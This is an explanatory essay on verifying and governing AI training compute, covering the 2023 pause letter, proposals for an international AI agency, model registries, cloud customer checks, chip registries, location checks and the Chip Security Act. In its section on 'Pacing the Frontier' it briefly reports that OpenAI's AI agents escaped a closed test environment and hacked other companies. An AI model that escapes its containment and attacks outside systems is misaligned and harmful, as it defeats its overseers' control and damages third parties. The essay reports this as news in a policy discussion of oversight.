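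Daley's example of such politics, taken from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, is the dispute over muffling a nuclear test by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but its effectiveness depended on uncertain assumptions about rock, construction and leaks. Opponents of a test ban chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheating state and argued that any remaining risk was too great. Supporters emphasised the difficulty of the method and the consequences for a state that got caught. Scientists could narrow the range of plausible answers, but governments had to decide how much risk to accept.

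The nuclear record doesn't always fit this pattern. Between 1972 and 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union went from verifying by satellite alone to stationing inspectors outside each other's factories. But each could destroy the other whatever the inspectors learned, which made the risk of inspections easier to accept. Daley points out that AI may offer no such balance. If a country believed that a lead in AI could become permanent, it would have little reason to let a rival see how far ahead it was. Baker had deliberately left aside whether states would want a treaty.

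Daley therefore considers a more limited agreement, in which the United States and China could keep training but would declare runs above a certain size in advance and let each other monitor them. He suggests that laboratories, chipmakers and government agencies test monitoring methods together before negotiations begin, measuring what each method detects and what information it leaks. Scientists did this for the test-ban network over two decades, which he thinks is far too slow for AI. He also wants the monitoring to detect a forbidden run before training ends.

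## Public calls in 2023 to track chips and create an international inspectorate

Baker had set aside the question of whether governments would want an AI treaty. In the spring of 2023, people outside the specialist field began asking for one. OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT the previous November and the more capable GPT-4 in March, and AI had become front-page news. Campaigners, company executives and the head of the United Nations took up two ideas from the research literature, that governments should know where the chips are and that an international agency should send inspectors, but few explained how an inspector would determine what a chip had been used for.

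### The pause letter

In its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all the main developers. If the labs didn't agree quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and Shahar Avin, the second author of the 2020 report on verifiable claims.

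The institute named no method for verifying the pause, and the limit itself was vague. A lab can't know how powerful a model will be until it has trained it. A cap on compute would be easier to apply, but OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute GPT-4 took. The institute later cited an outside estimate of 7,000% more than GPT-3, which comes to

71 × 3.14 × 10^23 ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 operations.

A rival lab that wanted to respect the pause, and anyone checking whether it did, would have had to rely on estimates like this one.

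By September more than 30,000 people had signed the six-month pause letter, according to the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). The six months ended without a pause.

### Yudkowsky's call to track every GPU

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent two decades warning about superhuman AI, refused to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. On 29 March he published his own demands in TIME. He expected superhuman AI built under anything like the conditions of the time to kill everyone on Earth. He wanted an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces, and he wanted all large clusters of graphics processors (GPUs) shut down. He also wanted states to cap the compute allowed in any training run, lower the cap over the years and "track all GPUs sold".

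If intelligence agencies found a country outside the agreement building a cluster, he wanted the members to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war. He was much less specific about detection, giving no figure for the cap, not saying who would keep the sales records and mentioning no security features on the chips. Tracking every GPU would also cover the gaming cards in home computers, which Shavit's directory leaves out.

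The falling cap was meant to keep up with better algorithms, which weaken any fixed limit. But it would make verification harder. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability halves every nine months, as it did for image recognition between 2012 and 2021. The cap would then have to halve four times in three years, so a cap of 10^25 operations would fall to

10^25 / 2^4 ≈ 6 × 10^23 operations,

which is about the size of Chinchilla's training run. At the end of 2025, by Shavit's formula, catching runs of that size would have taken about 17 times as many inspectors as catching runs of 10^25. Closing the large clusters would reduce this problem, because inspectors could look for the clusters instead.

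Readers debated the proposed airstrikes on the Effective Altruism Forum, under a post with the article's title, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. One commenter objected that attacking countries that had never signed "is not a treaty enforcement mechanism". Another replied that countries openly defying the ban on biological weapons could also expect retaliation, whether or not they had signed it, and that diplomacy and sanctions would come before force. In a note added on 31 March, Yudkowsky accepted that most agreements bind only their signatories and that his proposal was extraordinary. He cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent. Another commenter, Jason, pointed out that Israel's targets in such raids didn't have nuclear weapons.

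The disagreement depended largely on how likely people thought the catastrophe was. One commenter wrote that the plan made sense for someone who was more than 99% sure of disaster without it, but was "absolutely insane" for anyone who put the risk below 20%, as he thought most experts did.

Even someone who accepted Yudkowsky's estimate would need good evidence before ordering an airstrike. Satellite images can't establish what a data centre is used for, so the decision would depend on spies and sales records. A mistake could destroy an ordinary data centre and start a war.

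### Policymaking in the Pause

Two weeks after Yudkowsky's article, the Future of Life Institute published *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a brief for governments with seven recommendations, one of which is to regulate access to computing power. Developers would have to complete a thorough risk assessment before using large amounts of specialised compute. Governments would monitor how data centres on their territory used it. For this part, the institute pointed to a proposal that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, had drafted in 2022 with several employees of the AI company Anthropic.

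The brief was the only one of these public calls to name a security feature inside the chip. The institute wanted rules for the supply chain "such that chip firmware can alert regulators to unauthorized large training runs", and it cited Shavit's paper, published less than a month earlier.

But Shavit's firmware saves snapshots that an inspector may read weeks later, rather than raising an alarm. A single chip can't detect that a run is large, because it holds only its own part of the model, and it can't determine whether anyone has authorised the run. The design also still lacked an essential part, but a policymaker who read only the brief could easily have concluded that such firmware was nearly ready.

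The institute endorsed a blueprint by the economist Anton Korinek for a national AI agency that would have enforcement powers and would set the size above which the institute's rules would apply, for example at a certain level of compute. The institute didn't propose a threshold of its own.

The brief dealt more practically with gaps in existing chip controls. Since October 2022, the United States had required licences to export advanced chips to certain countries, but this gave officials no information about large clusters inside the United States. Chinese companies were also getting around the rules by renting computing power from cloud providers. The institute therefore wanted cloud providers and large chip suppliers to check who their customers were.

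### An "IAEA for AI"

In testimony to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for a new agency to license the development of large models, as well as for safety standards and audits, according to Quartz's *OpenAI sees the IAEA as the future model*. Six days later, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published a short post, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). The post repeated Altman's call at the hearing for an agency like the IAEA, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*.

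The three founders thought that AI systems could exceed experts in most fields within ten years, and that the most powerful ones would eventually need "something like an IAEA". This international authority would oversee any project above a certain threshold of capability or compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test them against safety standards and restrict how developers deployed them. Companies could start by adopting parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries could then write it into law.

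On detection, the founders wrote only that "tracking compute and energy usage could go a long way", without saying who would do the tracking. Energy use might reveal a large site, but not whether it was training a model. The founders also suggested that leading developers could agree to limit how fast AI capability grows each year. That limit would be even harder to verify, because inspectors could count operations but had no agreed unit for capability.

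The comparison with the IAEA was loose, because the agency leaves national regulators to decide whether a power station is safe enough to run, while the authority OpenAI proposed would both carry out inspections and regulate safety. The authority would also depend on governments to act when it found a violation, and OpenAI's post doesn't specify what they should do if a developer refused an inspection.

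António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told reporters on 12 June that he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only member states could create it. He didn't suggest a threshold, a method of tracking or a penalty.

### Conditions for buying chips

In September Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who then ran the start-up Inflection AI, told the *Financial Times* that the United States should use chip sales to set minimum standards. Buyers of NVIDIA's AI chips would have to accept at least the voluntary safety commitments that Inflection and other leading companies had made to the White House in July, which included outside testing of models before release.

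Suleyman's plan needed no new treaty or agency, since one American company dominated the market, and a buyer who refused the conditions would get no chips. But the United States would have the most leverage at the moment of sale. A buyer could sign the commitments and ignore them after delivery, and the seller would find out only if somebody monitored the training.

### Two designs from researchers

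Researchers published more detailed designs for international bodies that summer. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) described four possible institutions: a commission to build scientific agreement about the risks, an organisation to set standards, a partnership to spread access to the technology, and a joint project for safety research. Of these, only the standards organisation might monitor compliance, as the IAEA does. Most of the public calls had been for a single agency, whereas Ho and colleagues began by identifying what work needed to be done internationally.

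In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (August 2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues proposed an organisation that would certify countries instead of companies. Each government would regulate its own developers, and the organisation would check whether the government's oversight met international standards. Members could ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries and refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. The proposed organisation was modelled on the bodies that oversee civil aviation, shipping and measures against money laundering.

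This design has a clear penalty that is much milder than an airstrike, and the international body wouldn't need to see any company's weights. But it leaves the national regulator with the technical problem of checking what its developers were training. Customs officers would have trouble working out which imported goods a foreign AI model had helped to make.

| Proposal | What to track | Who would do it | Size | Consequence for violators | Technical means |
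|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, March | Powerful AI systems and large pools of compute | New regulators | "More powerful than GPT-4" | Government moratorium if labs don't pause | None |
| Yudkowsky in TIME, March | All GPUs sold | States in the agreement | A falling cap, no figure | Airstrike on the data centre | None |
| Future of Life Institute, April | Compute use in data centres, chip buyers | National governments | Left to national agencies | No access to large-scale compute without a risk assessment | Firmware that alerts regulators |
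| Altman's testimony, May | Large models | A new US agency | No figure | Loss of licence | None |
| OpenAI, May | Compute and energy use | An international authority | A capability or compute threshold, no figure | Restrictions on deployment | None |
| Trager and colleagues, August | Countries' regulation of AI | An international organisation | Set by its standards | Trade restrictions, including on chips | None |
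| Suleyman, September | Buyers of NVIDIA's AI chips | The US government | No minimum | No chips | None |

### Objections

Many critics thought the nuclear comparison was misleading. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, responded to the pause letter within days, arguing that containment was unlikely to work for language models because they cost far less to build than nuclear weapons and the knowledge was already widespread. Supporters could reply that they wanted to control only the largest runs, which need thousands of chips from a few suppliers. That is a good reply for frontier models, but it will hold less well as the same abilities become cheaper. The comparison is more useful for judging how much inspection states will tolerate, which is how Baker used it.

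A second worry was that licences would protect the companies that asked for them. At Altman's Senate hearing the psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the pause letter, warned that badly designed rules could shut out small companies that couldn't afford to comply. OpenAI's founders proposed exempting companies and open-source projects below "a significant capability threshold" from "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". A newcomer that crossed the threshold would still face the full cost of complying just as it began to compete with OpenAI, which could spread that cost over many more customers.

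Jeremy Howard, a founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, opposed any regulation of AI development and wanted governments to regulate how people use AI instead. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), he argued that licensing and surveillance would concentrate power in the few organisations still allowed to build strong models. Regulating only use is a problem for people who fear the most dangerous models, because nobody can recall a model after its weights have spread, so a rule about use may come too late.

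OpenAI's founders also raised the problem of surveillance, writing that stopping superintelligence would require "something like a global surveillance regime, and even that isn't guaranteed to work". They used this to argue for building it carefully themselves. The amount of surveillance a scheme needs depends on the size of the training runs it has to detect. Shavit's design would exempt individuals with a few chips and show inspectors hashes, whereas a falling cap on all training would eventually reach universities and hobbyists.

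The longest-lasting objection is that rivals won't join. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* argues that "democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development" and credits US export controls with helping to preserve a large lead in compute over China. China has little reason to open its data centres to states that intend to keep it behind. Yudkowsky answered in 2023 that a coalition of nuclear powers could act without a country such as Russia, by threatening its data centres. In 2026, Dean Ball of OpenAI gave a milder answer, that the United States and China would be enough to begin with and that their commitment would sway other countries.

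Public opinion in 2023 seemed to favour oversight of AI. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper on extinction risks, cites YouGov polling in which 78% supported a "global watchdog" for powerful AI and 82% didn't trust technology executives to regulate it. The paper took these figures from two groups that campaign for stricter rules, and people asked about a watchdog aren't told what inspections might cost. Three years later, a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (cited in josefely, *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, 2026).

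### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026 the demand came from inside the companies. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked at least two other companies. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, and that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

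A week later, employees of leading AI labs, including Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had more than 1,200 signatures the next day (Nolan 2026) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison 2026). The signatories asked the US government to support international work on "technical and governance tools" that would make it possible to deliberately slow the most advanced AI development. They were worried that AI systems would soon do AI research themselves and that progress would then outrun human control.

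*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the full text of the statement and a count of signatures at each company. About 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, and Sutskever, who had co-written OpenAI's 2023 post, signed it.

The employees asked for less than the pause letter had. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stresses that they wanted the ability to brake and didn't call for a stop. Their statement doesn't mention chips and proposes no threshold, agency or penalty. Its phrase "technical tools" could include on-chip logs or network taps, but the signatories didn't specify which tools they meant. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI came closest to the subject when he separately called for the capacity for "credible, verifiable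 international coordination". Geoff Penington, also of OpenAI, warned that companies coordinating a slowdown would run into antitrust law.

The vague wording helped attract signatures but also drew criticism. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had signed the 2023 letter, thought the statement played down the danger. He asked "what good are security measures?" against machines that can improve themselves. Monitoring training raises a similar question, since an automated research system might keep finding ways to get more from less compute. However, the chips that run such a system can also be counted, and an agreement could limit their number.

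### From nuclear inspectors to aircraft certificates

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in a June 2026 essay that AI models were now tools of global strategic importance. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that he called for compulsory testing by qualified outsiders for the dangers of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He proposed that a government agency could block models that failed, and gave the example of the US Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft before they fly. Such an agency examines the finished product, so it needs access to the model but does not need a record of every chip.

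In September he followed this with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which, according to the news agency ANI, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators inside a company could see training records that an inspector who had only a chip's hashes could not, and they could start without new hardware. But they need the company's consent, and they would be little help against a rival state that didn't let them in.

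Later that month, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular AI dialogue with China. Reuters reported that Beijing also agreed to talks. An incident channel lets one government warn another about an accident without either side having to prove anything about its training runs. Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?* reported that the two presidents were due to meet again in Shenzhen in November.

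Discussion of verification between the United States and China is taking place among researchers. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) draws on past cooperation to examine what the two governments could check about each other's AI commitments and the limits of such checks. The paper appeared on 24 November, and its twelve authors include scholars from both countries. One of them, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, signed the pause letter in 2023.

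### Chip tracking as export control

Governments have meanwhile tracked chips for a different purpose. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* assesses location verification, which would help regulators determine where a chip is, as a way to catch smugglers who break US export controls. Location verification would also help with Shavit's directory, though it wouldn't show what a chip is computing.

In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued rules aimed at Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in other countries. The Future of Life Institute had described this loophole in April 2023. The Institute for Progress estimates that such rentals could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. Companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil also need US licences for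 advanced chips.

Unlike most of the calls of 2023, the rules come with a number. According to UA.News' *US prepares AI chip licensing for foreign data centers*, which relayed a TechCrunch report before publication, they were expected to cover data centres or networks with the computing power of more than about 750 H100s. Running at full speed, 750 H100s would need

10^25 / (750 × 8.64 × 10^19) ≈ 154 days

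to reach the EU's compute threshold. A site could therefore need a licence long before it could train a frontier model in a reasonable time. Exporters and data centre operators would have to find out who owns and controls each customer, but the reported plans don't require them to find out what the customer trains.

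## Model registries, cloud customer checks and a chip registry, July to October 2023

Most of the public calls of 2023 depended on a new agency or a treaty. Between July and October, researchers published four narrower proposals, parts of which the US government could have started under its existing powers. The proposals called for collecting information from AI developers, cloud companies that rent out chips, and chip sellers and owners.

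### A national register of large models

On 12 July, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023), in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, argued that governments knew only what AI companies chose to tell them. Gillian Hadfield held a chair in technology and society at the University of Toronto, Tino Cuéllar was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Tim O'Reilly ran a technology publishing company. They compared the proposed registry to the registers governments already keep of corporations, securities dealers and laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

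Each country would keep a confidential register of generative models above a certain size and ability. Developers would describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would not hand over the weights or the data. In the United States, a secure office in the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security could run the register. Hadfield and her co-authors thought existing laws on export controls and sensitive information might be enough to begin with.

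A developer that gave false or inadequate information would face substantial penalties, including at least removal from the register. Removal would be a serious penalty because deploying an unregistered model, or buying its services, would also be illegal. Customers would therefore ask for proof of registration, which would help enforce the rule. The rule would have little effect on a developer that kept its model for internal use.

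The threshold would lie slightly above GPT-4's level, so it would be as hard to apply as the pause letter's limit. The register would not include audits, which the essay mentions only as a possible later step. A developer could leave a dataset out of its description, and officials would have no training record to check the description against.

Hadfield and colleagues expected nearly everyone who registered to mean no harm, but argued that a register would still help the police by revealing the people who avoid it. But a list of registered models doesn't show which ones are missing, so officials would need information from someone other than the developer to find them.

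The three also deliberately asked for less than the EU's draft AI Act, which would have put details of models in a public database and attached further duties. They wanted only confidential disclosure at first, and hoped that running the register would teach officials enough to design better rules later. Hadfield returned to the idea in 2024 with McKernon, Glasser and colleagues. Their paper *AI model registries* proposes that developers report a model before its public deployment, so a model used only inside a company could go unreported.

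### Reporting and licences for "frontier" models

In the same month, 24 researchers, including Hadfield, Shavit, Avin and Brundage, published a longer plan for regulation, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). Several of the others worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. The plan covers models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon.

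The plan has three parts: safety standards, ways for regulators to see what developers are doing, and ways to make developers comply. Regulators could begin with voluntary disclosure, then make reports compulsory, send auditors and protect whistleblowers. A supervisory authority could demand documents, visit sites and impose fines.

Anderljung and colleagues would add licences only for the riskiest activities, and only if milder rules looked inadequate. A licence to deploy a model would work like the approval of a new medicine. They also considered a licence to develop one, because thieves can steal a model before its release and companies often use models internally first. Before training, the developer might have to show that it could protect the weights and had assessed the risks. There are precedents for regulating development. US laboratories that keep certain dangerous germs must register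 with the government and accept inspections, and anyone who tests an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate.

A rule that applies during development needs a trigger that developers can check before the model exists. Anderljung and colleagues had no definition of the covered models that satisfied them, but in an appendix they give a compute threshold of 10^26 operations as an example, without recommending it. That is about four and a half times the outside estimate of GPT-4's training compute, and they estimated that the compute alone would cost around $100 million. They liked that a compute threshold is simple and objective, and that anyone able to cross it can probably afford to comply.

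Anderljung and colleagues also describe how the threshold could fail. Better algorithms would weaken it over time, so they suggest lowering it by a formula as models improve on standard tests, much as US law adjusts sums of money for inflation. Developers could also cross the threshold in stages. If one company trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and published the weights, and another added 2 × 10^25, the model would have had 1.1 × 10^26 operations of training, though neither company would have done that much. Anderljung and colleagues would therefore place some light conditions on publishing models within a factor of ten or a hundred of the threshold. The EU has since dealt with part of the problem by making the second company count the first one's compute.

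A dishonest developer could undercount its compute. The plan's auditors and whistleblowers might catch this, but the plan includes no independent measurement of compute. It also doesn't specify which agency would be in charge. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that licences could entrench the companies that hold them, industry experts could capture the regulator, and a government could abuse its power over which models exist. They also recognised that developers might move abroad, and proposed applying the rules to any model that people in the country can use, since companies would still want those customers.

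### Checks on cloud customers

Cloud providers are a second source of information because they bill customers for the chips they use. By July 2023 the United States had banned sales of its best AI chips to China, but Schneider, Fist and Heim (2023) pointed out in *How to Enforce The Chip Ban* that Chinese companies could still rent them from cloud providers. The speech-recognition company iFlytek, which the US government had blacklisted over human rights abuses, was doing so legally.

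In October 2023, Egan and Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* set out a full proposal for compute providers to identify their customers, adapting the rules that require banks to do so. Brundage and colleagues had suggested this in a few lines in 2020, and Microsoft had since called for it too.

The cloud company would ask a large customer for its registration documents, the names of its directors and, in general terms, why it was renting the chips. It would also identify the customer's ultimate owners, usually anyone with at least a quarter of the shares. It would keep records and report customers who matched a high-risk profile to the Commerce Department. Warning signs would include strong links to a country of concern, unclear funding, or a request for far more compute than leading models need. The department could order the company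 to cut a customer off.

Egan and Heim would start with a threshold at the compute used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, a model from Anthropic, which would affect only a handful of customers. Cloud companies charge by the chip-hour, so they can estimate the operations without seeing the customer's data. With the outside estimate for GPT-4, the threshold would be

2.2 × 10^25 / (10^15 × 3,600) ≈ 6.1 million H100-hours.

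A provider would get a warning when a customer reached 50% of the threshold and another at 80%, and would cut off anyone who reached it without an identity check. The method overstates the size of any single training run, since chips rarely work at full speed. Egan and Heim add that developers typically use two to four times as much compute on a project as on the final run. This is harmless for an identity check, since it only means that some customers are checked early.

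They opposed a complete ban on Chinese customers because those customers would turn to providers elsewhere. They also considered renting out computing power easier to control than selling chips, because a cloud provider can cut off a customer at any moment, while a government can't take back an exported chip or see how its buyer uses it.

US banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000, so people began splitting large sums into smaller ones. A developer could likewise avoid customer checks by dividing its work among several cloud companies or hiding behind shell companies. Egan and Heim think this would be harder than splitting cash, because a large training run needs chips with fast connections to each other, and customers normally have to negotiate orders of that size with a sales team. Cloud companies could compare customer lists to catch this, though doing so might break antitrust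 law. A cryptographic technique called private set intersection would let two companies find their shared customers without revealing the rest.

Cloud companies may not check their customers carefully. From 1972 to 1985, many US banks ignored their reporting duty because regulators didn't enforce it, and reports rose sharply only after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Egan and Heim therefore wanted meaningful fines and possibly rewards for whistleblowers.

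A customer can also lie about what it is doing. The provider doesn't look at the customer's code or data, and running a popular model can use as many chips as training one. Egan and Heim suggest looking at how the customer has connected its chips, which tends to differ between training and running a model. They also mention proof of training as a later possibility, but the first methods had already failed against determined forgers.

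The largest omission is companies such as Google that can train in their own data centres, where no cloud provider can report them. Egan and Heim wanted to consider including such companies, but thought this would probably take a new executive order. The government already seemed to have the authority to cover cloud companies. In January 2021 President Trump had ordered the Commerce Department to make them verify their customers' identities to combat hacking, but two and a half years later the department still hadn't done so. The executive order of October 2023 took up the idea again for foreign customers.

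### Random inspections of exported chips

Smuggling was another way to evade the ban. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, had no reliable way of knowing where exported chips were supposed to be. On 24 October, CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), by Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald, proposed a registry of exported chips, backed by random inspections.

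The exporter would report each chip's identity number and buyer. The registry needed no new law, because the bureau could make this a condition of export licences it would normally grant, as it already did for some high-performance computers. Owners would then report when they resold, lost or destroyed a chip. Shavit's directory of chip owners worked in much the same way, but it was meant to cover the world's chips and lead to checks on training. The CNAS registry was meant only to establish whether each chip was still where its owner claimed.

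Every two weeks, the bureau would draw identity numbers at random and give the owners a short deadline to present their chips for inspection. To save money, owners could post the chips to one of about thirty US trade offices abroad. An official would read each chip's identity number with a plug-in scanner, look for signs of tampering, check that the parcel came from the right place and return the chip within a day or two. If a chip didn't arrive, the bureau could investigate the owner, visit its premises and temporarily forbid further sales to it.

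The number of inspections comes from the formula Baker used. If 10,000 of a million exported chips have been smuggled, a 90% chance of finding at least one missing requires 229 inspections. Repeating this every six months takes about 460 inspections a year, or roughly one chip in 2,000.

CNAS estimated that a programme able to inspect up to 30,000 chips, enough for a stock of 70 million, would cost about $11 million a year, and a pilot less than $1 million. Inspections would barely disrupt data centres, because about 5% of their AI chips probably fail each year, which is about a hundred failed chips for every one sent to an inspector.

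The scheme is much less likely to detect small-scale smuggling. If smugglers took 1,000 of the million chips instead of 10,000, inspectors would have a 20% chance of finding one missing in six months, and 37% in a year. CNAS accepted this because a leading AI laboratory needs thousands of chips or more, but several small smuggling networks could together supply such a laboratory. CNAS also suggested inspecting trusted cloud companies less often and exempting purchases of eight chips or fewer, provided that few buyers used the exemption.

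Smugglers could also use the failure rate as an excuse. An owner of 10,000 chips could report 500 as broken each year without attracting attention, and sell them. The bureau would have to see the broken chips too, or watch their destruction, as Baker suggested in his own scheme. The posting option works only if an owner can't fetch a chip back from China before the deadline, and an owner in a neighbouring country might be able to.

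The scale of chip smuggling was very uncertain. Fist and Grunewald guessed that hundreds of controlled chips, or perhaps a few thousand, would reach China in 2023, and that a determined effort could bring in thousands to tens of thousands a year. In 2025 they estimated that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, according to CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025). The inspections were designed to detect 10,000 smuggled chips, the bottom of that range.

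### Technical limits on exported chips

When the Commerce Department tightened its chip export controls in October 2023, it also asked the public for ideas about limits built into the chips, including whether a technical feature could stop a buyer from combining large numbers of them to train powerful models. A chip with such a feature might be safe to export, because a university or hospital could use it but nobody could build a large training cluster from it. The department did not propose a design.

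A registry can reveal afterwards that a chip has gone missing, while a built-in limit would still apply to a smuggled chip. But the limit would have to withstand an owner with months to attack it. CNAS (2024) commented on the new controls the following February and cited the registry paper. Later, rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposed a similar bargain, in which the bureau would use its existing powers to relax the rules for chips that are harder to smuggle or misuse.

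### Asking a chip where it is

By 2025 the discussion had moved from mailing chips to checking them over the internet. To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a random number, which the chip signs with its secret key and sends back, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so if the reply arrives within 2 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 200 kilometres away.

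Suppose an exporter registers a chip in Singapore and the server is there too. Shenzhen, in southern China, is about 2,600 kilometres away, so a chip there would need at least

2 × 2,600 / 200,000 = 0.026 seconds,

or 26 milliseconds, to answer. The owner can make a chip answer late but not early, so it can't pretend to be closer than it is. The method can't prove which side of a border a chip is on if both sides are near the server. It also fails if somebody extracts the chip's key and lets another machine in Singapore answer, and a chip with no internet connection can't answer at all.

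This would check every chip and cost less than sending inspectors. The bureau could use the help, because it has fewer than 600 employees and just under $200 million to police all sensitive US exports, according to *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress tried to make such checks compulsory. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton sponsored a version in the Senate, according to FDD Action (2026), a group that supports the bill. According to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*, the original text would have required every covered chip to have a location verification mechanism before it could be exported.

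The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act 42–0 on 26 March 2026 (Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*). A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting NVIDIA processors to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026).

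The committee's version is more flexible than the original. Its main provisions, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department a year after the bill becomes law to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism must reliably show whether somebody has illegally diverted the chips, and it could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as regular audits at the buyer's site. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, signed statements from companies and location signals from the chip as three options. Manufacturers would also have to report credible information about diversion, and the department would study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security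 Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

By early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, and on 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval it needed, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Negotiators had not yet released the final text of the defence bill, and both chambers still had to vote on it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the chances were good, but a year earlier NVIDIA, with White House support, had got another chip measure removed at the same stage.

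### The dispute over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that NVIDIA's representatives had said in technical discussions, though never in writing, that the company could of course do the tracking. Newsroom America, which relayed the interview, reported that NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

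On 30 November NVIDIA announced that it would require its "neocloud" customers outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Neoclouds are smaller cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Eastland reports that the software can track where processors are, for audits by the US government. This suggests that collecting the information is practical, which weakens the industry's doubts. It doesn't prove that a location check can withstand a customer trying to defeat it, since NVIDIA has more reason to expect cooperation from a paying customer than a regulator has from a smuggler.

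Supporters of the bill have a strong case that paperwork and occasional visits are no longer enough. *Pass the Chip Security Act*, a Washington Examiner opinion article, reports that defendants in a recent smuggling case allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to move labels from one machine to another. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* also describes networks that passed audits with replica servers while the real chips went elsewhere. An inspector who read the chips' identity numbers electronically, as CNAS had proposed, should have noticed that a dummy had none.

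Rehman, who admits to having no legal training, makes the opposite criticism, that the bill asks too little. The audits it describes are "periodic" but not necessarily random or unannounced, so an owner could have the right chips in place on the day of an audit. The department could also choose audits or company statements and never require location signals. A dishonest buyer can sign a false statement as easily as a false order form, so the bill's value depends heavily on which option the department picks. Rehman also considers a year too long to wait.

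Opponents worry that a government could track its suppliers' chips around the world. NVIDIA's objection to "backdoors" applies less to a location check than to a kill switch, since a chip can report its location without allowing remote shutdown. A foreign buyer may still dislike telling the US government where its computers are, and may look for another supplier.

Congress has also considered paying people to report smugglers. The Senate passed a separate bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, in May 2026. Whistleblowers would receive between 10% and 30% of the fines resulting from their information, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill still needed a vote in the House. Informers could help most with small thefts, which random inspections are likely to miss.

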